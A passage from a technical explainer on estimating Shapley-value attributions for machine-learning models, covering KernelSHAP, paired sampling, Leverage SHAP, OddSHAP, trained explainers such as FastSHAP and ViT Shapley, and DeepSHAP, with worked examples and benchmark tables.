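The values are exact, but the fit is poor because no additive game can reproduce the interaction between "not" and "bad". The fit predicts 2.5 for "not" alone, when the actual score is −1, and it is off by 3.5 on four of the six coalitions.

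For any number of players, one can see why the kernel works by moving a little credit from player j to player i. At the best fit, this must not reduce the error. The move only affects coalitions that contain exactly one of the two players, so the condition involves only those. Pairing them up, with T standing for a coalition that contains neither player, gives

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{\sum_T \mu(T\cup\{i\})\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_T \mu(T\cup\{i\})}$$

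Subtracting one player's Shapley formula from another's gives a weighted average of the same differences, in which T has weight |T|!(n − |T| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. The kernel weights are these weights times (n − 1)/n, and this constant factor cancels in the average. The fit and the Shapley formula therefore give the same difference between any two players' values. Because the sum constraint also gives both sets of values the same total, the values themselves are equal.

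### Sampling the coalitions

The full fit still needs all 2ⁿ coalitions. KernelSHAP instead samples coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel and fits the regression to that sample. Each model call then helps estimate every player's value. The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 196 patches, about 17% of the draws either show exactly one patch or hide exactly one.

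Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but they could not prove that the estimates are unbiased for a finite sample. To check for bias, they ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census-income model. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs, and its variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, as with permutation sampling.

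A provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP uses the exact matrix that the original regression estimates from the sample. Across four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,300 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. A model without interactions helps to explain this. The original regression recovers such a model exactly once it has enough distinct coalitions, while the unbiased version still has sampling noise.

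KernelSHAP originally did not indicate how many samples are enough. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest values. The same calculation gives error bars, which would be useful for many published heatmaps.

### How KernelSHAP differs from LIME

LIME's linear fit gives more weight to coalitions closer to the full input, and it can add a penalty to keep the explanation simple. It doesn't require the attributions to add up to the output. Lundberg and Lee describe these choices as heuristic and show that they do not generally produce Shapley values.

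Suppose a LIME-style fit to "not bad film" has no penalty and halves a coalition's weight for each hidden token. The values become 3.67 for "not", 0.67 for "bad" and 0 for "film". The value for "bad" is now positive because the fit gives more weight to coalitions close to the full text, where "not" is usually visible and "bad" therefore raises the score. The fitted model also predicts 1.22 for the full text instead of 2.

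These numbers exactly solve a different problem, so more samples would not bring them closer to the Shapley values. They could even be more useful to someone who only wants to know about small edits to the text. The choice of kernel therefore also affects which quantity is estimated, although choosing Shapley values determines the kernel.

### The 2017 experiments

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with LIME and with a permutation method that samples each feature separately. They explained one input for each of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. For each sample size, they repeated the estimate 200 times and plotted the spread for one feature. KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than the permutation method for the same accuracy, and LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

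This comparison somewhat favoured KernelSHAP. The permutation method did not go through whole orders, which would have let it reuse model outputs. KernelSHAP also used a lasso regression, which suits a tree that does not use 97 of its features.

Chen and colleagues later ran a broader benchmark on tree ensembles, where the true values can be computed exactly. KernelSHAP with paired sampling, which also uses each sampled coalition's complement, converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that estimate each feature's value separately did better, probably because they can make more model calls for the features whose contributions vary most.

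In two further experiments, Lundberg and Lee asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit in small games. In the first, a sickness score was 5 for either fever or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. When both symptoms are present, each has a Shapley value of 1. In the second, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won $5, the highest of their scores. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers among 30 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. The experiments tested whether people find this division natural, and the games were so small that they did not involve estimation.

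Lundberg and Lee's last experiment used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each method had to pick out the pixels that led the network to predict an 8 instead of a 3. They then masked 20% of the pixels and measured the change in log-odds over 20 images. Masking changed the prediction more for methods closer to the Shapley values. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples per explanation, which is practical for a four-layer network but requires a lot of compute for most current models.

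### Different random seeds, different explanations

Many users use far fewer samples than that. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) note that published work on text typically uses 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. They tested whether the resulting explanations remained stable when the random seed changed.

They took two fine-tuned BERT classifiers. One classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other, trained on the MNLI dataset, identifies how two sentences are logically related. For 500 texts from each dataset, they computed the Shapley values with five random seeds, replacing hidden tokens with padding. They compared each pair of runs using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also counted how many of the top five tokens each pair had in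 common.

| Estimator | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared top-5 tokens | Yelp: squared error | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 20.4 |
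| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 89.5 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 128.1 |

With 200 samples, two explanations of the same Yelp review typically share only one of their top five tokens. Both use the same classifier, units and removal rule, so the disagreement is entirely estimation error. The small overlap shows that the most important tokens change, whereas a low rank correlation alone could come from harmless reshuffling of dozens of unimportant ones. Masking the top tokens also lowered the classifiers' accuracy less when the rankings came from 200 samples than when they came from more.

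Permutation sampling looks best on Yelp, but the comparison is less clear than the correlations suggest. KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples has slightly more overlap in the top five, and on MNLI it is about as stable and takes less time. The sample counts also measure different things, because one order requires roughly one model call per token. For a sentence pair of 40 tokens, 25 orders take about 1,000 calls. That is an eighth of KernelSHAP's 8,000, yet permutation sampling was slower on MNLI. Yang and colleagues attribute the slowness to updating the values one token at a time. The algorithm doesn't require this, since the software knows every coalition in an order before the first call and could process them in batches. (Their introduction gives the 183 seconds as KernelSHAP's running time, but the results table assigns it to permutation sampling.)

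Stable estimates could still be wrong, so Yang and colleagues also compared KernelSHAP with the 25-order estimates. On MNLI, the correlation was 0.74 with 8,000 samples. Two runs of permutation sampling had a correlation of 0.75, so the two methods appear to be converging on the same values.

### Why long texts are worse

Stability fell as texts got longer on both datasets, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large effect that single words and short phrases can have on the label, which means a good sample has to cover all of them. A longer text contains more of these phrases, so a limited sample is more likely to miss some.

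Token rankings also become less reliable as the number of tokens grows, for two mathematical reasons. KernelSHAP estimates the difference between two tokens' values only from coalitions that show one and hide the other. For any given pair, these make up 28% of the draws with 20 tokens but 17% with 200. The same total is also divided among more tokens, so neighbouring values in the ranking are closer together and a smaller error can swap them.

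This second reason also explains why a low squared error does not ensure a stable ranking. Suppose the values of 100 tokens sum to 1, so the average is 0.01. If a typical error is also 0.01, the mean squared error is 0.0001, which rounds to 0.00 in a table. But the errors are as large as the values, so the ranking is mostly noise. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 25 samples had a squared error of 0.00 but a rank correlation of 0.04.

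The squared error on Yelp rises to 0.82 with 200 samples before falling again, probably because many reviews have nearly as many tokens as there are samples. The regression then has barely enough data to determine the values, so small differences between samples have large effects. With only 25 samples, many solutions fit equally well, and regression software typically returns one with small values. Two runs can then be close in squared error even if they identify different tokens as important.

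Yang and colleagues regard a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable, but reaching it takes thousands of samples and about half a minute per review. They address this by training a second model to predict the values directly.

### Convergence on 196 patches

Images divided into patches need even more samples. Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on 100 photographs with the fine-tuned vision transformer from their work on masked images. KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge. With about 120,000 model calls, its estimates for the target class had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values.

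Even with paired sampling, full convergence took 300,000 to 1.2 million calls per image, or 30 minutes to two hours. The stopping rule was Covert and Lee's, with a threshold of 10% instead of 1%. An estimate could therefore still have a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest patch values, which is enough to reorder many of the patches in between.

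## Getting accurate values from fewer model calls

Explaining a single image of 196 patches with KernelSHAP can take more than 100,000 model calls. Researchers have reduced the number of calls per image in two ways. Some choose the coalitions for each image more carefully to get more information from every call. Others train a separate network to predict the Shapley values directly, so that most of the calls happen once, during training. For a given value function v, both approaches estimate the same Shapley values and differ only in computation and accuracy.

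### Pairing each coalition with its complement

The simplest improvement is *paired sampling*. Whenever an estimator evaluates a coalition S, it also evaluates the complement Sᶜ, which shows the players that S hides. Experiments had shown for years that pairing reduces error, but *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gave the first general proof of why it does.

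Every value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

Swapping S for its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Suppose a coalition S contains player i. In the formula for i's Shapley value, v(S) appears once, with a plus sign and the weight (|S|−1)!(n−|S|)!/n!. The complement lacks i, so v(Sᶜ) appears once, with a minus sign and the same weight. Each pair therefore enters the formula only through v(S) − v(Sᶜ), which is twice the odd part.

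The "not bad film" game splits as follows.

| Visible tokens | v | v of the complement | Odd part | Even part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −1 | −4 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| bad | −4 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| film | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| not, bad, film | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The odd part of the empty coalition is −1. Whichever tokens are already visible, adding "not" raises the odd part by 2.5, adding "bad" lowers it by 0.5, and adding "film" leaves it unchanged. These changes of 2.5, −0.5 and 0 are the tokens' Shapley values. The even part contains all the variation in a token's contribution from one order to another.

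In permutation sampling, pairing means also running each order in reverse. The word "not" adds −1 in one direction and 6 in the other, so a single order and its reverse average exactly 2.5. Averages over unpaired orders approach that value only slowly.

Pairing gives exact values here because no interaction involves more than two tokens. It does not help in the three-patch game, where the score is 1 if at least two patches are visible. Patch A adds 1 when it joins second and 0 otherwise, so it adds the same amount in an order and its reverse. The reversed order therefore uses extra model calls without giving new information. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that pairing is not guaranteed to help, although unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset they tried.

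The same argument explains why pairing helps KernelSHAP. Suppose that at some coalition a fitted game is off by o on the odd part of v and by e on the even part. Its errors on the coalition and its complement are then e + o and e − o, and their squares add up to 2e² + 2o². Because the cross terms cancel, the regression fits the two parts separately, and a poor fit to the even part no longer affects the estimated values. Adding terms for pairs of players to a paired regression therefore does not change these values. The next terms that can help are for groups of three.

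### Leverage SHAP

Pairing does not determine which coalitions to draw. KernelSHAP draws them in proportion to the Shapley kernel, which Musco and Witter (2024) describe as a heuristic choice in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws them in proportion to *leverage scores* instead. In a regression, a data point's leverage score measures how strongly that point can pull the fit towards itself. Statisticians already knew that sampling by leverage score gives a nearly optimal fit from few points.

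Here the data points are coalitions, and there are too many to compute a score for each, but Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition S is proportional to one over the number of coalitions of the same size. The kernel weight of a coalition with s players contains the factor 1/(s(n−s)), while the squared length of its row in the regression is proportional to s(n−s) once the constraint on the sum is eliminated. These factors cancel, so sampling by leverage means picking a size from 1 to n − 1, all equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With 196 patches, about 1% of the draws show or hide exactly one patch, compared with 17% for KernelSHAP.

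Leverage SHAP comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of its fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error, after an expected number of model calls of

$$m=O\Bigl(n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\epsilon\,\delta}\Bigr)$$

For fixed ε and δ, the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of players. The theorem's bound on the regression error also limits the mean squared error of the values to at most ε times the smallest possible regression error. That smallest error is zero for a game without interactions and large for a game with strong ones. In "not bad film" it is 8.17, so guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.001. The formula also leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give the number of calls for a particular image.

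In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about 50% less error on average than the KernelSHAP implementation in the SHAP library. That implementation is a strong baseline because it already pairs its coalitions and avoids drawing the same one twice. The advantage was largest when there were few model calls per player and when v was a noisy average. Musco and Witter note that later work has proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

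### Richer fits

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP fit an additive game to v, so strong interactions in v leave a large error that makes the estimates noisy. Several newer methods fit a function closer to v.

PolySHAP (2026) adds terms for groups of players to the regression. When fitted to all the coalitions, the best fit has exactly the same Shapley values as v, because projecting a point onto a plane and then onto a line in that plane gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the line. Here the plane represents the games with group terms, and the line represents the additive games. But the number of terms can be large. An image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and 1,235,780 triples, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms.

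Other methods train gradient-boosted trees to predict v(S) from a list of which players are visible. The prediction is the sum of many decision trees' outputs, with each new tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A fast algorithm then computes the exact Shapley values of this tree model. SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, assume that a few interactions account for most of v and search for them. ProxySPEX does this by fitting boosted trees and extracting their largest interactions.

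These surrogates can be accurate with few calls, but they are not generally *consistent*, meaning that their estimates need not reach the Shapley values of v as the number of calls approaches 2ⁿ. The estimates are the surrogate's own Shapley values, which differ from those of v unless v has the assumed form. KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and PolySHAP are consistent, and RegressionMSR (2025) makes the tree approach consistent too. By linearity, the Shapley values of v are those of the trees plus those of the remainder, v minus the trees' prediction. RegressionMSR computes the trees' values exactly and estimates the remainder's by sampling, so a better tree fit leaves less to estimate.

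### OddSHAP, step by step

OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, combines paired sampling, tree surrogates and a richer regression. It describes v with *Fourier terms*, one for each group T of players. The term for T equals 1 if an even number of T's members are visible and −1 if an odd number are. If T has an odd number of members, swapping a coalition for its complement reverses the term's sign. The odd part of v is therefore described by the terms for odd-sized groups, and OddSHAP can leave out nearly all the terms for even-sized groups, which describe the even part.

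1. Draw m coalitions in complementary pairs, with all sizes equally likely, and call the model on each.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results. If there are fewer than ten calls per player, stop here and return the trees' Shapley values.
3. Use ProxySPEX to find the largest terms in the trees for odd-sized groups of three or more players. Keep enough of them to have one term for every ten calls, counting the n single-player terms.
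4. Compute the odd part of v for each pair, and fit it by weighted regression on the single-player terms and the selected groups. A constraint ensures that the final values have the correct sum.
5. Convert the fitted coefficients β into Shapley values:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

In the three-patch game, each single patch has a coefficient of −1/4 and the trio has 1/4. Patch A's value is therefore −2 × (−1/4 + 1/12) = 1/3, as it should be. The trees only affect which terms enter the regression. A poor selection makes the estimates less accurate for a given number of calls, but OddSHAP remains consistent.

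Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with other estimators on eight games, explaining 30 predictions in each with about 100 model calls per player. The table gives the mean squared error in millionths for four of the games, and the average rank over all eight.

| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 tokens | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Cancer, 30 features | NHANES, 79 features | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
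| OddSHAP | 46 | 13 | 4.2 | 58 | 1.50 |
| RegressionMSR | 31 | 10 | 300 | 240 | 2.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 77 | 35 | 32 | 620 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP, up to triples | 80 | 38 | 40 | not run | 3.25 |
| Boosted trees alone | 360 | 46 | 420 | 700 | 5.00 |
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 120 | 110 | 3,500 | 5.62 |

OddSHAP has the best average rank, but RegressionMSR has a lower mean error on both games that involve neural networks. On the vision transformer, OddSHAP has a slightly lower median error (8.6 against 8.9). Both methods are much more accurate than permutation sampling, whose squared error is inversely proportional to the number of calls. To match OddSHAP, permutation sampling would need about nine times as many calls on the patches and 13 times as many on the tokens.

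OddSHAP's lead comes from the other six games, which explain tree ensembles trained on tabular data. These games are weak evidence about images and text, because Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more players are negligible in most of them but substantial in the two neural networks. FFD-RD, a rival method that treats all such interactions as zero, had an error of 0.64 on the cancer data but 530 on the vision transformer.

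The neural games are also very small, with 14 tokens per text excerpt and a 4 by 4 grid of patches per photograph. Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values, which for a neural network means running the model on every coalition, 16,384 for the tokens and 65,536 for the patches. The tabular games can be larger because tree ensembles have a fast exact algorithm. The budgets in the table cover 8.8% of all coalitions in the text game and 2.6% in the image game. With 196 patches, 100 calls per player would cover a negligible fraction, and nobody can compute the exact values to check the result.

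The extra terms clearly help when there are enough calls to fit them. With 10,000 calls, they reduced the error at least sixfold compared with a fit without them, although 10,000 calls is more than half of all coalitions in the text game. Adding too many terms caused overfitting, which made the estimates worse. The regression also becomes slow with many calls, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of calls. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms when the number of calls is large.

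### FastSHAP: one network for all inputs

All of these estimators start again from nothing for every input. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead trains a network, called the explainer, to output the values of all players in one pass. Researchers call this *amortization*, because it spreads the cost of training over many later explanations. The loss is KernelSHAP's regression error averaged over the training inputs:

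$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here v_x is the value function for input x, φᵢ(x; θ) is the explainer's output for player i, and S is sampled from the Shapley kernel. The exact Shapley values solve this regression when the sum of the outputs is fixed, so the explainer can learn them from a few random coalitions per input, without exact values as training targets.

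A final step makes the explainer's outputs add up to the required total by spreading any discrepancy equally over the players. If the raw outputs for "not bad film" were 3, 0 and 0.5, they would sum to 3.5 instead of 2, so this step would subtract 0.5 from each, giving 2.5, −0.5 and 0.

### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues applied this loss to vision transformers. Their explainer, ViT Shapley, is a vision transformer with an extra attention block and three further layers, and it outputs one value per patch for every class. It explains the classifier they fine-tuned to handle masked patches. They started training from a copy of that classifier and used 32 coalitions per image at each step, drawn in complementary pairs.

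They proved that the loss limits the explainer's error. If 𝓛 is the explainer's loss and 𝓛* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi-\phi\bigr\|_2\le\sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)},\qquad H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$$

The left side of the bound is the average distance between the predicted and exact lists of values. For 196 patches, H is about 5.85. Suppose an explainer predicts 1, 1 and 0 for "not bad film". Its loss is 9.67, while the exact values have a loss of 8.17. With H = 1.5, the bound is √(3 × 1.5) = 2.12, which equals the distance between the two lists. The two sides are always equal for a single input whose predicted values have the correct sum.

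This example also shows why the bound cannot certify an explainer's accuracy in practice. Even the exact values have a loss well above zero, and 𝓛* is unknown for a real image, so we could not tell from a loss of 9.67 alone how much of it comes from the explainer's mistakes. The theorem does justify the training procedure, and it supports choosing between two explainers by their loss on held-out images.

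Covert and colleagues tested ViT Shapley on ImageNette (ten classes of everyday photographs), MURA (bone and joint X-rays), and Pets (37 breeds). They compared it with other ways of scoring patches. RISE averages the output over 2,000 random masks, and leave-one-out removes a single patch at a time. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network. Two methods read the attention weights, and the rest use gradients. A good method has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

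| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion | Pets insertion | Pets deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.945 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.946 | 0.505 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.936 | 0.653 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.890 | 0.466 |
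| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 | 0.899 | 0.802 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.876 | 0.494 |
| Plain gradients | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.876 | 0.519 |
| VarGrad | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.847 | 0.835 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 | 0.837 | 0.672 |
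| GradCAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.837 | 0.717 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

ViT Shapley has the best score in every column except Pets insertion, where it practically ties with RISE. The deletion scores are more informative than the insertion scores. On ImageNette, inserting patches in random order scores 0.951, which leaves little room for a better ranking to score higher. Some of the weak results depend on implementation. Computing SmoothGrad on pixels instead of on the network's internal vectors for the patches improves its deletion score on Pets from 0.834 to 0.488.

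The comparison somewhat favours ViT Shapley because the tests remove patches the same way its training did, with attention masking and the fine-tuned classifier, whereas RISE and leave-one-out were computed by setting patches to zero. Part of the gap may therefore come from the removal rule rather than from Shapley values or the explainer.

Covert and colleagues also measured *faithfulness*, the correlation between the summed values of a random set of patches and the drop in output when those patches are removed. ViT Shapley scored 0.711 on ImageNette, 0.707 on MURA and 0.590 on Pets. LRP came next with 0.705, 0.646 and 0.567, so only the MURA lead is clear. The gaps were much larger for classes other than the correct one. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley scored 0.672 for those classes, while most other methods had strongly negative scores. Many of those methods produce similar maps for every class,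 so they can't show which patches would support a different answer.

On 100 ImageNette images, KernelSHAP run to convergence had a better deletion score than the explainer (0.589 against 0.691). Both use the same v, so most of this gap is presumably estimation error in the explainer. The explainer's values had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged KernelSHAP values for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. That is good enough to locate the important part of an image but not to rank patches with similar values.

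### An explainer for text

To explain their two BERT text classifiers, Yang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of thousands of texts, using 25 random orders for each, and then trained another BERT model, with one added linear layer, to reproduce those estimates. This explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, while KernelSHAP with 200 samples takes 3.47 seconds per Yelp review.

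The next table shows how well each method's token ranking agreed with the 25-order estimates, which served as the reference because exact values were infeasible to compute.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| FastSHAP adapted to text | 0.18 | 0.23 |
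| Second run with 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer is more accurate than estimates from 200 samples on both datasets. It is also more accurate than estimates from 2,000 samples on Yelp, but much less accurate than them on MNLI. MNLI had fewer training examples (9,815, against 25,000 for Yelp), and its labels depend on how two sentences relate, which may be harder to learn than which words are positive or negative.

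Yang and colleagues attribute FastSHAP's poor result to memory limits, which allowed only small batches and 32 coalitions per text. The number of coalitions is unlikely to be the whole reason, because ViT Shapley also used 32 per image. The small batches or the way FastSHAP was adapted may matter more.

A trained explainer always gives the same attributions for the same text, unlike KernelSHAP, whose results vary with the random seed. But the explainer itself still depends partly on the seed used in training. When Yang and colleagues retrained it on the same data with different seeds, the rankings from two versions had a correlation of about 0.77. A user who sees only one version can't detect this variation.

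### Additive explainers

FastSHAP's explainer can use the whole image when it assigns a value to one patch. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) restricts the explainer to a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one feature or a small group of features. A term counts only when all its features are visible, and dividing each term equally among its features gives the Shapley values. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP learned the values more accurately than FastSHAP, although the data came from functions that suit this restriction.

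Restricting a model to a sum of contributions from small groups of features does little harm to its accuracy on some tables. For predicting the tree species on a plot of land, an additive model of this kind was 82.2% accurate, against 80.4% for an ordinary neural network. But in classifying photographs of 200 bird species, a convolutional network was 65.0% accurate, while a model that added up separate contributions from single patches was 33.2% accurate. Allowing blocks of 3 by 3 patches raised this to 46.8%. An explainer of this form would therefore miss much of what the convolutional network does.

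Enouen and Liu take the gap as evidence that Shapley values themselves oversimplify such a network. Estimating the values is a separate matter, because they are well defined however strongly the network's patches interact, and a more flexible explainer or enough sampling can approximate them.

### When training pays off

Training the ViT Shapley explainer on two graphics processors took 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA. Each explanation then takes about 10 milliseconds. KernelSHAP with paired sampling needs roughly 40,000 model calls to match the explainer's accuracy on an ImageNette image, which takes about four minutes at the speed Covert and colleagues report. For ImageNette, training the explainer therefore saves time after about 300 images, or twice that if their KernelSHAP runs used a single processor.

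The text explainer has to be used on more inputs before it saves time, because its training data take so long to compute. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough for good performance. Estimating the Shapley values takes 184 seconds per review, or about 255 hours in total. KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, which is slightly less accurate on Yelp, takes 33 seconds per review, so the explainer saves time only after about 27,500 reviews.

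*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends FastSHAP to networks that simulate physical systems such as air flow, where the number and position of the measuring points can change between inputs. Its explainer outputs a density over space, and adding this up over a region gives that region's value. The paper reports a break-even point of 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, which is high partly because the sampling methods in the comparison used only one or two thousand model calls per explanation.

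Sampling with few model calls was not always accurate. In one fluid simulation with 1,024 points, KernelSHAP used about two model calls per point, and its values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the reference values. OperatorSHAP's values had a correlation of 0.90.

All these thresholds assume the model stays the same, since a new version of the classifier needs a new explainer. Stiller and colleagues expect that few people outside industry will need so many explanations of one unchanged model. For someone who wants to understand a handful of predictions, sampling takes less computation.

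### Inputs unlike the training data

A sampling estimator calls the model on parts of the input being explained, so with enough calls it converges even for an unusual input. An explainer relies on patterns it learned from other inputs, so its predicted values may be wrong if a text contains rare words or comes from a different source. These errors can be hard to notice because the values are the same on every run and still have the correct sum if the final adjustment enforces it.

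Yang and colleagues tested a mild shift by applying a classifier and explainer trained on Yelp reviews to sentences from film reviews. The rank correlation with the reference was about 0.50, down from 0.61 on Yelp but still slightly better than the 0.46 from KernelSHAP with 100 samples, which took about 90 times as long. Both datasets consist of English reviews with positive or negative labels, so the test provides little evidence about larger shifts. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on such explanations without checking them.

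Starting from the explainer's values and averaging in a few sampled orders for the same text can make them more accurate. On Yelp, adding two orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.64, while two orders alone gave 0.52. With five orders, the combination reached 0.71 and sampling alone reached 0.69, so the explainer helps most when there is time for only a few new model calls.

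## DeepSHAP: passing contributions backwards through a network

Sampling methods and trained explainers use only a model's outputs, so they work for any kind of model. A neural network is a chain of small operations, and the Shapley values of most of these operations can be computed with one line of arithmetic. DeepSHAP computes these local values and multiplies them together from the output back to the input. With 100 background examples, it needs about 100 forward and backward passes, even when each pixel is a separate feature. The result is usually only an approximation of the network's Shapley values, and more computing time does not remove the error.

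### Comparing activations with a reference

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input, or baseline, and records every unit's activation in each run. It then divides the difference between the two outputs among the differences in the activations of the units below, layer by layer, down to the input.

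Gradients also pass backwards through a network, but they measure the effect of a tiny change and can be zero for inputs that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and neither a tiny change nor setting one input to zero alters it, as in the "1 OR 1" problem. DeepLIFT compares this output with the output at a reference of (0, 0), which is 0, and attributes 0.5 of the increase to each input.

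### The algorithm

DeepLIFT's basic quantity is the *multiplier*, the contribution of x to y divided by the change in x. DeepSHAP uses it as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and on one background example, and store all the activations.
2. Compute a multiplier for every component. In a linear layer, it is the weight. A function with one input, such as ReLU, owes its whole change to that input, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. This is DeepLIFT's *Rescale rule*.
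3. Combine the multipliers with a chain rule, which multiplies along each path and adds up the paths:

$$m_{x_i\to z}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to z}$$

4. Multiply each input's combined multiplier by its difference from the background example, which gives φᵢ = mᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
5. Repeat for every background example and average the results.

Lundberg and Lee originally used the average input as the only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proving that one has to compute attributions against each background input separately and then average them. Suppose the model is ReLU(x), the input is 1 and the background values are −1 and 1. The average background value is 0, and using it as the reference gives x a contribution of 1. Comparing the input with each background value separately gives contributions of 1 and 0. Their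 average, 0.5, is the correct marginal Shapley value.

SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples, and the computation required grows in proportion to their number, N. The standard error of the estimated average falls as 1/√N, a rate the documentation mistakenly gives for the variance. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples therefore takes ten times as much computation and reduces the standard error about threefold.

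### One unit by hand

The Shapley values for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), can be calculated by hand. The output is 2 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. So x₁ adds 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, an average of 1.5. The input x₂ adds 0 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, an average of −0.5.

The difference x₁ − x₂ and the ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 1, so the Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1. The weights are 1 and −1, so the contributions are 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 for x₁ and 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 for x₂. The rule assigns x₂ the full −1, although x₂ cannot lower the output when x₁ is absent.

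DeepLIFT's other rule, *RevealCancel*, separates the positive contributions to the sum from the negative ones and treats them as two players. Here the positive part is 2 and the negative part is −1:

$$\Delta y^{+}=\tfrac12\bigl[f(2)-f(0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(1)-f(-1)\bigr]=1.5$$

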